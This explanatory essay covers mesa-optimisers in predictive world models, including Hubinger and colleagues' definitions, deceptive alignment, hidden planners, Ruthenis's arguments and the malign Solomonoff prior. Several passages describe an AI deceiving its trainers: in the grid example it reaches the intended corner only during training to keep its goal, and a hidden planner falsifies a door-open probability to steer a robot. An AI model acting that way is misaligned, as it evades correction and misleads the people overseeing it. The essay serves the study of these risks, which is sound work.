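# Mesa-optimisers in learned world models: why a predictive model might contain a planner, and when that is unlikely

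## What are mesa-optimisers, world models and model-based reinforcement learning?

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term, which is now standard in AI safety. A world model is a learned component that predicts observations or future states, often given a proposed action. Many designs for AI agents combine a world model with a separate component that chooses what to do. This is called model-based reinforcement learning.

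The worry about mesa-optimisers in world models is that a model trained only to predict might come to contain a planner with a goal of its own, and might then choose its predictions to serve that goal. Steven Byrnes, who specialises in the safety of model-based agents, wrote in the discussion under *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that this is quite unlikely in such agents.

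### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start of training the weights are random and the outputs are useless. The network receives an example and returns an output, and a formula (the loss function) measures how bad that output is. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next example. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step:

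$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

This is gradient descent. In an example from Byrnes's *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), the calculation for a network that draws pictures might show that the red value of pixel 287 changes at a rate of −0.3472 with respect to weight number 98,528. Backpropagation gets this information for every weight in one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas changing each weight slightly in turn would take 1,000,001 runs for a network with a million weights.

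The engineers choose the data, the loss function and the general shape of the network, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network carries out. Usually they cannot work it out from the weights either, so it is an open question what sort of procedure training has found in any given network.

### The 2019 definitions

One possibility is that training has found a search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through a space of options (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights for those with a low loss, and so is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves.

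A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no search; its human designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are likewise produced by optimisation but do not optimise anything themselves. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on what happens inside it, and good results alone are not evidence either way.

Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, explained on the podcast AXRP why the definition depends on a network's internals rather than its behaviour. One network may search while another relies on a large stock of accumulated rules of thumb, and the two can behave identically on every training example but very differently on something new. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that hardly anyone can say what a network's internals are doing. Hubinger agreed, and regarded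 this as part of the problem. The 2019 paper concedes that there is no general and precise account of what counts as search, so it is hard to establish whether a given network is an optimiser. It adds in a footnote that it is unclear whether internal search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

The base optimiser is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the base objective is whatever it uses to score networks. If the network it produces is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective by which it ranks its own options is the mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimiser is one level below the training process and a meta-optimiser would be one level above it.) Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to mean the network itself, described by the kind of algorithm it runs, and warn against picturing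 a small agent that has emerged somewhere inside it. A world model is often itself a trained network, so the term can apply to it even when it is only one part of a larger system.

Nobody writes down the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues express its relation to the base objective in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy (rule for choosing actions) by its own lights:

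$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\, \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training picks the weights $\theta$ whose policy $\pi_\theta$ does best on the base objective. That policy is whatever does best on the mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, which does not appear in the first expression. Training scores the behaviour and never compares the two objectives directly, so any mesa-objective that leads to the right behaviour on the training examples will score well.

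Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes, where it earns 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same score for everything the agent does. The agent then faces a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to a blue door, as intended. It may fail to navigate the new maze and reach nothing. Or it may steer competently past the blue door to a red object. This last outcome concerns Hubinger and colleagues because the agent can still navigate well but is pursuing a goal its training was not meant to produce.

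Closing the gap between base objective and mesa-objective is the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is the gap one step earlier, between what the programmers intended and the base objective they wrote down. (Byrnes uses "inner alignment" for a different gap, between two parts of a reinforcement learning agent.)

Testing the agent with blue doors would reveal a mismatch like the one in the maze. Deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal performs well in training because doing so serves that goal, is harder to catch. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B, in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and only the first two count as training. If the agent goes to B during training, an update changes its objective to A, and it will have reached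 B once in total. If it goes to A in both training runs, no update follows, and it can go to B in the remaining three. A planner that has this information and maximises its total visits to B therefore goes to A only during training.

That calculation makes three assumptions. The agent's objective has to extend across updates to its weights, since otherwise later runs would not matter to it. The agent has to have some model of being under selection and of what the selection favours. It also has to expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues list all three as necessary conditions, and distinguish between showing that they are possible and showing that they are likely.

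The idea of a mesa-optimiser is older than the term. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which the LessWrong Wiki dates to about 2016, describes how heavy optimisation of a system can turn it into an optimiser, or "daemon". The standard example is human beings. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and in one lineage it produced brains that make plans. People use those brains to pursue food, company and much else, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues keep the example but drop the word "daemon", which they thought misleading and too suggestive of a person. They also say they do not expect the comparison with evolution to survive close scrutiny. The example shows that an optimisation process can produce an optimiser with other aims, but not how often gradient descent would do so.

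### World models and the agents that use them

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The rule that produces this number, called the reward function, can be simple, such as giving 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, or it can combine many signals. The agent's task is to get as much total reward as it can over time, which can mean accepting a low reward now to get higher rewards later.

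For this the agent needs an estimate of how promising a situation is, beyond the reward it brings at once. That estimate is the value function, also known as the critic. The value of a state $s$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps ahead contributes 7.29. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the agent becomes "more far-sighted" (Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*). The expectation depends on the agent's later behaviour, so Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines value relative to a policy. In practice the agent has to learn an approximation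 of $V$ from experience, and the approximation can be wrong.

Some agents learn directly which actions tend to be rewarded. A model-based agent also has a world model, which learns what the agent's actions lead to. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an architecture, proposed by the computer scientist LeCun, in which the world model fills in what the senses have missed about the present and predicts plausible futures, including those that would follow from a sequence of actions under consideration. The planner, or actor, proposes and chooses actions. It may run an explicit search or use a learned policy.

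In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot at a junction can turn left and climb a ramp, turn right towards a door that may be shut, or wait. For each option, the planner uses the world model to predict the next state. It then adds the reward for the step to the discounted value of the predicted state, $r + \gamma V(s')$, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Option | Predicted result | Reward for the step | Value of the result | Score |
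|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | On the ramp | −1 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Right | Door open (30%) or shut (70%) | −1 | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4 | 5.66 |
| Wait | At the junction, running late | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |

The planner sends the robot left. If the world model had predicted an 80% chance that the door was open, the expected value on the right would be 16.4, the score would be 13.76, and the robot would turn right. The different prediction changes the action even though the reward function, the value function and the planner stay the same. The world model still doesn't rank the options, and it doesn't need to represent whether ramps are better than doors.

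Real systems plan more than one step ahead by searching over sequences of actions. In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) describes a design that searches for actions that the world model predicts will fulfil a task, subject to further objectives that act as guardrails. LeCun writes of minimising costs rather than maximising rewards, but Byrnes still counts the architecture as model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes's own picture of a future general AI, in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), has the same parts: a world model, a value function and a planner, which all keep learning, and a reward function that the programmers supply. The value function takes the world model's internal variables as input, so it can assign a value even to an abstract idea, such as differentiating both sides of an equation.

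### Designed planners, better guesses and hidden planners

Search can turn up in such an agent in several places, and arguments about mesa-optimisers go wrong easily when people run them together.

The robot's designers built in its planner, so nobody needs to wonder whether training produced it. The planner searches over actions and ranks them, which makes it an optimiser under the 2019 definition. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar agent, TreeQN, which has a built-in tree search, as an optimiser "by design". A designed planner can still be dangerous, and Byrnes's claim about hidden planners does not imply otherwise. He thinks a designed planner would be dangerous by default. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he argues that capable agents built on reinforcement learning and search would tend towards ruthlessness, though he places today's large language models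 mostly outside that class.

A world model can also use search only to make predictions. If the robot's camera delivers a blurred image of the door, the world model might try out several interpretations (open, shut, ajar with a trolley in front of it), check each against the preceding frames and keep the one that fits best. This is a search over options with an internal criterion, so it is a mesa-optimiser if training produced it. Byrnes argued in 2021 that searches of this kind are close to inevitable in a good predictor and not dangerous. If the criterion is slightly off, so that it tracks accuracy in familiar buildings but fails in a strange one, the mesa-objective doesn't match the base objective, as in the maze with the red doors. But the result is a bad guess about a door, which further training will correct, and Byrnes calls that "a capability problem, not a safety problem".

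A hidden planner is a mesa-optimiser inside a component meant only to predict. It chooses its outputs by their expected effect on its own goal. Suppose that, at the junction, everything the world model has computed points to an 80% chance that the door is open. An ordinary predictor passes 80% to the designed planner, and the robot turns right. If a hidden planner's goal would be better served by having the robot on the ramp, it passes on 30% instead, so the robot turns left. The hidden planner has steered the robot solely by changing the prediction that the designed planner receives. The false prediction isn't tested, because the robot never goes to look at the door.

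An ordinary prediction error of the same size would have had the same effect. We therefore cannot tell from the 30% figure alone whether the world model was mistaken or was pursuing a goal, because that depends on why the model produced the figure. If the hidden planner were also deceptively aligned, it would produce no false figures during training, since accurate predictions would be the best way to keep its goal intact.

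Researchers disagree about how firmly the harmless kind of search can be separated from the dangerous kind. A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 post, whom he addressed as an author of the 2019 paper, objected that training might produce a network with goals about the outside world merely because such a network is simpler, even if nothing in training rewards its effects on that world. Byrnes doubted that it would be simpler, because a predictor can do its job without being able to plan in the real world, but he did not claim great certainty.

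A similar doubt is whether each part does only what its label suggests. Byrnes thinks it matters a great deal that a model-based agent has separate data structures for the world model and the value function, each with a known role and update method, even if both are unreadable masses of numbers. A commenter on his 2023 post replied that planning and valuing "may easily leak into the world model" unless the designers actively prevent it, and that one should look at the architecture and training methods instead of the names. Byrnes allows that his answer depends a lot on the details of the system.

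## Why might training a predictor produce a planner?

World models are trained to predict, not to plan, but a recent textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), warns that a mesa-optimiser can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, even one that only predicts the next word, because searching for a good answer can work better than memorising one for every situation. This reasoning goes back to the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which listed conditions that make mesa-optimisers more or less likely. That paper was mainly about agents that choose actions, and some of its conditions apply less well to predictors.

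### When search beats stored answers

A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network can learn the game without learning to search through possible moves. Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a response to each. The best chess programs of 2019 combined learned rules of thumb with a tree search that programmers had written. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

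Hubinger and colleagues base their explanation on when the work of finding good behaviour happens. Training can do it in advance by tuning rules of thumb, which then have to serve in every situation. Or the trained network can do it when it is used, with only one situation to deal with. They measure this work in bits. Each bit halves the number of options left, so 10 bits narrow 1,024 options to one.

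In their model, an environment contains $N$ situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training supplies $P$ bits in total. Building a searcher that contributes $x$ bits in every situation uses up $f(x)$ of them, and the rest go into tuning, spread evenly over the $N$ situations. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest. One more bit of search adds 1 to the total and takes away $f'(x)/N$, where $f'(x)$ is what that extra bit costs in training. Search is therefore worth adding as long as $N$ is greater than $f'(x)$.

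As an illustration, let training supply 1,000 bits and let every bit of search cost 20.

| Number of situations | All tuning ($x = 0$) | Half and half ($x = 25$) | All search ($x = 50$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 125 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25.5 | 50 |

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it leaves out a serious obstacle. Gradient descent moves in small steps, nearly all of which have to lower the loss, and half a search algorithm may be useless. They call this the problem of reachability. If the first 400 bits used on a searcher added nothing, the remaining 600 would provide only 30 bits of search, and search would do better only with more than 33 situations. Even with that many situations, gradient descent might never get past the 400 useless bits.

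The model also fits prediction less well than action. A video predictor meets endless new scenes, but $N$ is the number of situations that need different behaviour, and a single rule about gravity covers a falling cup, ball or brick. Search is more useful when the answer has to be worked out from scratch, such as the arrangement of objects that would produce a blurred image, or the next line of a proof. Looking ahead can also help with next-word prediction, because the best guess about the next word often depends on where the sentence is going. This is true even though training scores one word at a time, an apparent short-sightedness that *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes.

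The argument gives a reason to expect search inside some predictors, but much less reason to expect a hidden planner. The formula counts bits of optimisation but does not specify the objective, and the obvious use of those bits in a predictor is to find the interpretation or continuation that fits best.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping tasks narrow as a precaution, for instance by building many specialised AI services instead of one general system. A world model for a single warehouse would be narrow in this sense, unlike one meant to predict anything a camera might record.

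### Compression, capacity and memory

Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network on one long, intricate maze. A list of every turn would take a lot of space, while a general method for finding paths is fairly short. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though the training data contained only one.

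This carries over to prediction when the data record something finding its way. A path-finder would help to compress footage of rats that have learned a maze, but it would be no help with footage of a river. (Whether a planner could be a shorter explanation of the data than the world model itself is a separate argument, and a more contested one.)

The conditions that concern the network apply whether it outputs actions or predictions. A lookup table that learns the output for each input separately can never be a mesa-optimiser. A network that can express a wider range of algorithms is more likely to be able to express an optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues single out recurrent networks, which feed results from one time step into the next. Any network also has a limited number of weights, so training for the best performance within that limit favours compressed solutions.

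Most training methods are also biased towards simplicity. Engineers may add this bias deliberately, by penalising complicated weights or making different parts of the network share them, but neural networks tend to fit simple functions even without this. Gradient descent lacks one pressure towards compact designs that evolution has, because it sets every weight directly, while evolution selects DNA, which has to specify a whole brain indirectly.

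Limits on running time have the opposite effect. Search takes many steps, so a network that has to answer quickly does better with rules worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues offer a related, speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. Memory loosens the time limit because it lets a network store intermediate results and continue a computation later. Many predictors have some memory. A video model may carry a state from frame to frame, and a language model reads back the words it has already produced.

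### Predicting people who plan

The presence of people in the data is the condition that carries over best. People sometimes make plans, so a system that predicts them well has to represent planning somehow. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might do this by running a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another". They think a system with such machinery could probably use it for its own optimisation. This can matter even when the task isn't about people, provided people produced the data, as they did for nearly all text.

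The delivery robot's world model might have to predict which way a woman carrying a parcel will turn at the junction. A rule such as "most people go right" would be good enough at first. A better predictor would infer that she is heading for the post room, compare the routes, find that the ramp on the left is shorter and predict an 85% chance that she turns left. It would then be running a small planning routine, which takes a goal and ranks the options for reaching it.

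The goal in that routine is hers. If she were carrying a lunch tray, the world model would set the goal to the canteen instead. Training scores the forecast on whether she turned left, not on whether the parcel arrived. If she always takes the long way round out of habit, a good predictor will predict that, whereas a planner whose own goal was to deliver the parcel would choose the ramp.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. One, which they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the observation that anything able to simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. The conclusion is that the system will use this ability to discover that controlling people is useful, and will act on the discovery.

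Cohen and Hutter reply that such a routine must be given a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what the actions do, and that it returns only a plan. If it plans how to manufacture computers by sending emails and using a bank account, it returns a list of keystrokes, and no computers are made unless something sends the emails. The routine directly changes only the values in the memory of the machine it runs on. Running the routine would carry out its plan only if the available actions were those same changes to memory, and predicting a person never requires that kind of plan.

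This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that representing a plan is already dangerous. It doesn't show that the machinery will never serve another purpose. For that to happen, training would have to supply a goal that stays the same from one input to the next and let it influence the predictions, and the need to model people does not explain why training would do either. (A simulated person who tries to act outside the model is a different problem, which depends on what the model's outputs can affect.)

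A predictor might also represent people's plans wrongly. Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument by David Krueger that "achieve X" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would". A network biased towards simplicity might then learn the simpler concept and produce superhuman plans when asked to imitate a person. They answer that the data would be strong evidence against this. Human plans contain many visible shortcuts and mistakes, such as the woman's detour, and a model that predicted human behaviour in most contexts but perfect planning in a few would be more complicated than one that predicted human behaviour throughout.

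### From early shortcuts to a general reasoner

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations (the theoretical study of goal-directed systems), thinks it plausible that training a very advanced world model on prediction alone would produce a misaligned mesa-optimiser. His example is a network trained to predict the second part of a surveillance video from the first. At first this looks safe. Although goals have to refer to something in a world model, a world model doesn't need goals, so training only for a world model should produce only a world model.

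He begins by noting that nobody knows how to train for a world model directly. Engineers instead train a network on a proxy, such as predicting the rest of a video, answering questions, or getting a good score from a second network, and rely on it learning a good world model in order to do well. But training reinforces anything that improves performance on the proxy.

Early in training, the network barely represents the scene behind the pixels, and each step of gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The network therefore learns shallow rules, perhaps that a dark patch moving left will keep moving left. Some of these rules deepen as the world model develops, but others stay the same and prevent the network from learning better ones.

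In an earlier piece, *Convergence Towards World-Models*, Ruthenis explained how crowding out might work. A system's score may depend on a distant feature of its environment, while an early rule controls a nearer feature that usually changes with the distant one. Because the early rule already achieves most of the available score, a later rule that targets the distant feature would add too little to displace it.

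There is evidence of shortcuts like these in language models. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that models that learn to predict each word from the correct preceding words can pick up spurious shortcuts and struggle to learn the right planning mechanism, even for trivial tasks. This supports Ruthenis on the early stage of training, but it raises a difficulty for the rest of his argument, because here the shortcuts interfere with planning.

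Ruthenis then supposes that training somehow arrives at a general reasoner. Deliberate reasoning is more powerful than the blind adjustments of gradient descent, so a sufficiently capable reasoner inside the network could improve the world model faster and predict better from the same data. He expects the reasoner would almost certainly be deceptive, but training would still favour it because training selects only for accurate predictions.

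Ruthenis says he is unsure how plausible the step from the early rules to the general reasoner is. The rules would have to become more and more sophisticated until one of them turned into a general problem-solver. A more detailed world model needs more advanced rules to make use of it, which favours this development. But the rules may reach a limit on their complexity before they amount to general reasoning.

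*Convergence Towards World-Models* sketches how the middle stage might go. A rule can respond to a situation with a fixed action, a table lookup or a search through the world model for actions that would bring about some result. The search may at first cover a single subject, such as chess. But a good search algorithm works for any goal, so the network can save memory by sharing one copy among all its rules. The result would be a general planner that serves a mixture of goals.

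The system in Ruthenis's sketch, however, acts on its environment, and its score depends on the results of its actions. A network that predicts the second part of a recorded video cannot affect what the video shows, so searching for ways to change it would not improve the network's score. The closest thing to a predictor in the sketch is an image classifier, which works out from the pixels what is in the scene and then uses that to determine whether there is a dog.

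Ruthenis also points out that the inner reasoner would see only one data point (a video) at a time, along with whatever the weights already contain, while gradient descent uses the whole training set. Ruthenis suggests that this may not matter much, because gradient descent cannot produce a reasoner directly. It has to build part of the world model first, so by the time a reasoner appeared, it would have statistical knowledge to draw on.

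The claim that the reasoner would improve the world model faster than gradient descent still needs qualifying. In an ordinary network, computation during a prediction does not change the weights. If the reasoner discovered something new about how doors work, the discovery would be gone by the next video unless gradient descent stored it. The reasoner would therefore have an advantage mostly on unusual videos. On ordinary ones, stored knowledge would give the same answer sooner, and Ruthenis accepts that a penalty on running time would count against the reasoner. A network that keeps a memory from one input to the next would lose less of what the reasoner discovered.

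Even if a reasoner did arise, its private goal probably would not survive further training. Cohen and Hutter discuss a deceptive imitator in which one part predicts what a person would do and another decides whether to output that prediction. During training the decision is always yes, so they argue that gradient descent should replace the deciding part with a constant or put its weights to better use. If the two parts share weights, Cohen and Hutter expect the ability to decide otherwise to fade, much as a network trained on both pictures and audio would lose its skill with audio if it were then trained only on pictures. They admit that their argument depends on the architecture and is not conclusive.

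Ruthenis's reasoner is a harder case for them because it produces the good predictions itself. If its goal is a separate part that only approves those predictions, their argument applies and gradient descent should gradually remove the goal. If the goal drives the reasoning, and the reasoner predicts well as a means to it, gradient descent can't remove the goal without damaging the predictions. Ruthenis's argument doesn't show that the second arrangement is more likely. The aim of predicting accurately could drive the same reasoning without another goal.

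Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* proposes compressing large amounts of data into a symbolic model that people can read. He still thinks it ought to be possible to produce an "inert" model with no agent on top, but he lists as an unsolved problem that the process building the model might develop goals of its own.

### Stored results instead of search

A network trained on enough footage of the corridor might not need to plan the woman's route. It could predict "left" directly from "parcel, afternoon, this junction", because it has learned how such scenes usually continue. Beren Millidge argues in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* that nearly all of today's machine learning works this way.

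A direct optimiser computes its answer afresh for each input $x$, by looking for the output $y$ that scores best on some objective $U$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\, U(x, y)$$

An amortised optimiser has learned a function $f$ from examples of inputs and good answers. It does its optimising over the weights $\theta$, during training, and afterwards only has to evaluate the function:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(y, f_\theta(x))\big], \qquad \hat{y} = f_{\hat{\theta}}(x)$$

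The term "amortised" refers to spreading the large amount of computation used in training over all the later uses, each of which needs little. A direct chess program needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, but an amortised one must train on millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct program would find the best move, while the amortised one would produce the best possible description of its data, including the players' mistakes.

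Millidge argues that this matters for safety, because a direct optimiser can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before, while an amortised one should mostly stay close to its training data. If someone asked a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, the most accurate continuation would be what people today would write when speculating about such a book. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) allows, however, that under some conditions a model might predict people with abilities that nobody in its training data had, though not abilities beyond those of any conceivable human. The more a predictor can extrapolate in this way, the less it can rely on stored plans.

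Millidge thinks amortised training might still put a direct optimiser inside the learned function, because solving some problems directly may be the best way to get the right answer. He is fairly uncertain about this, but thinks the main constraint is architecture. Tree search needs repetition and branching, while a standard language model computes each word in a single pass of fixed length. As a possible example of optimisation within one pass, he cites the finding that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally. A search could also extend over many passes, because each word the model writes becomes input for the next. In principle, the model could even hide intermediate results in its choice of words. Scratchpads and external memory would make such a search much easier, because they are designed to carry information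 forward.

Several readers thought that Millidge was too confident about what search requires. One pointed out that the space of possible feed-forward networks is very large, and that nobody knows whether it contains direct optimisers. A chess network mentioned in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives some support for this caution, because it internally represents the best moves up to three half-moves ahead. Another reader saw language models' skill at imitating goal-directed people as a sign that they do something close to search internally. The reply was that rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour.

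A more basic objection is that the distinction isn't new. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, an enthusiastic summary by another writer, had trouble telling Millidge's picture apart from the 2019 one, since a direct optimiser "sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer". The objection is largely right. A direct optimiser that arises through training is a mesa-optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues had already said that a network of well-tuned rules of thumb is more likely when developers spend far more computation on training a model than on running it. Millidge's version is clearer about how the two kinds of system should behave on unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't establish which kind training a large predictor will produce. One critic of the original post remarked that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling", including dangerous systems.

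The balance of computation has also shifted from training towards use for some models, because a model that reasons at length before it answers spends much more computation on each use. Millidge regards step-by-step reasoning in language models as a basic form of direct optimisation. A world model inside a planning agent usually has less room for a search. The planner may query it hundreds of times before choosing one action, so its designers have good reason to limit the time and computation each prediction takes.

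## Could a planner be a simpler explanation of the data than a world model?

A world model that can predict a whole building has to store many details, such as the floor plan, the habits of the staff and the way each door swings. A planner might need to store only a goal and a general ability to reason. It could recognise that accurate predictions serve the goal, and work out the details of the building whenever it has to predict something. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore favour the planner. This argument comes from work on an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, where researchers can state it fairly exactly. Applying it to neural networks takes several more steps, most of them doubtful.

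### Weighing every program by its length

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence of bits by considering every computer program that could have produced it. Let $U$ be a universal machine (a simple abstract computer that can run any program) and let $|p|$ be the length of a program $p$ in bits. The prior probability of a string $x$, in the form given by *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, is

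$$P(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}$$

A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 13 bits gets an eighth of that. To predict the next bit, the method discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far. It then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output 1 next with the total weight of those that output 0.

In theory this works very well. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the data, the method never discards it, so the predictor's total loss is at most 1,000 bits however long the sequence is. (A predictor loses 1 bit when it gives a probability of 1/2 to what actually happens, and about 10 bits when it gives 1/1,000.)

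*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses two well-known problems with Solomonoff prediction. Its weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and no computer can calculate them. Defenders reply that different machines lead to the same predictions as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. Neth's dilemma is that these approximations do not always converge to the same predictions. The choice of machine matters for the argument about planners because a difference of a few dozen bits can decide the result.

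### Agents inside short programs

In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some short programs that fit real data contain agents who predict well in order to gain influence. Suppose people use Solomonoff induction to predict the output of a camera, and base important decisions on the predictions. The obvious program for this data simulates the physics of our universe and reads off the camera's output. The laws of physics may be short, but the program also has to specify the planet, the device and the moment, which takes many more bits.

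A rival program simulates a different universe with simple laws over a very long time and reads bits from an easily specified place in it. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could produce universes in which life evolves. The inhabitants might eventually spread, learn their own physics and conclude that other civilisations use Solomonoff induction to make decisions. They could work out what data those civilisations would want to predict, and write matching bits wherever a short program would be likely to read them. The program simulating them would then predict the camera correctly and keep its weight. When an important decision came up, they could write different bits to change the prediction in their favour.

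Mark Xu's summary, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), argues that a program that runs a simpler universe and points to its inhabitants' simulation of our world may be shorter than one that runs our world directly.

Christiano thinks the rival program can compete because its inhabitants target only data that matter to someone's decisions. If one string in a quadrillion matters in this way, this saves about 50 bits compared with a program that has to single out the camera from everything else. Even an unlikely choice adds few bits. If a civilisation would try this with a probability of 1/1,000, that adds only 10.

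Nobody knows the real numbers, so these are invented for illustration. If the laws take 200 bits in both universes and the camera's location takes 300, the direct program has 500 bits. In addition to the laws, the rival needs 250 bits to single out the camera's data, 10 for the inhabitants' decision to try and 20 for the place where it reads its output. That makes 480 bits, so the rival starts with about a million times the direct program's weight. If the output place took 50 bits instead of 20, the rival would have 510 bits and the direct program would start with about 1,000 times the rival's weight.

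The inhabitants would have serious difficulty finding the output place, because the output has no effect inside their universe and so they cannot observe which bits leave it. In Christiano's scenario, they guess by writing to many simple candidate places at once, knowing that most of the effort will be wasted. He thinks that a deliberate attempt like this would still succeed far more often than a camera built by people who knew nothing about output rules. But the inhabitants would be using resources to gain influence they would never see, without being able to check their guesses, and each unusual motive they need makes the program longer.

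Cole Wyeth, previously sceptical of the argument, partly accepted it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts. Under its prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so extra bits are needed to specify that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. A hypothesis that describes a universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers already implies most of that information, without the extra bits.

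Wyeth still lists many obstacles. The other universe has to be simple, produce life fairly early (since specifying a very late time takes more bits) and have enough computing power to run many simulations. Its inhabitants have to care about influencing universes they can never visit, and may have to coordinate with rivals who are trying to do the same. The hypothesis also loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

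David Matolcsi (2024) gives an argument that doesn't depend on program lengths in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines an honest oracle that has to predict whether, in ten years, humanity's president will approve of having gone to war with neighbouring aliens or of having given in to their demands. The ordinary evidence favours war. But a civilisation could use few resources to run millions of simulations of an oracle at such a moment, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in one. It expects the simulators to have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and to arrange its later observations to favour giving in. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in, and the real civilisation gives in.

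This oracle's only aim is accuracy, so it is not a hidden planner. The harm comes from its belief about whether it is in a simulation, and the agents who benefit are outside it. In Christiano's version, the agents are inside one of the programs that the predictor uses, which is much closer to a hidden planner. Matolcsi also thinks people shouldn't rely on the oracle's probabilities alone, because a decision in the real world affects far more than the same decision in a simulation that takes little compute. People who weigh outcomes by importance should therefore act mostly as if they were in the real world, even if they probably aren't.

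A commenter objected that the oracle could not infer what simulators want, since any value is as likely as its opposite. Matolcsi answered that all simulators would want their targets to hand power to an AI that works out the simulators' values and serves them. But he doubts that the argument matters in practice for now.

### What the planner has to store

As part of his wider case that prediction could produce planners, Ruthenis argues that a planner that derives its world model at run time is probably much simpler than a detailed model of a particular scene. Hubinger describes a similar problem in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He points out that powerful optimisers with simple objectives can be very short, and that many of them would benefit from doing well in training, but few have the objective that the designers intended. He adds in a footnote that this doesn't carry over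 straightforwardly to real machine learning.

The first difficulty is that a planner would still need facts that can't be derived from general principles. For example, the delivery robot's world model might store the fact that the post room closes at four, and a planner would also have to store this or find it in its input. Other knowledge follows from a few rules. Tables of perfect play in chess endgames can take up petabytes, but a program of a few kilobytes can compute them from the rules of chess. A network might likewise save space by deriving some of its answers instead of storing them.

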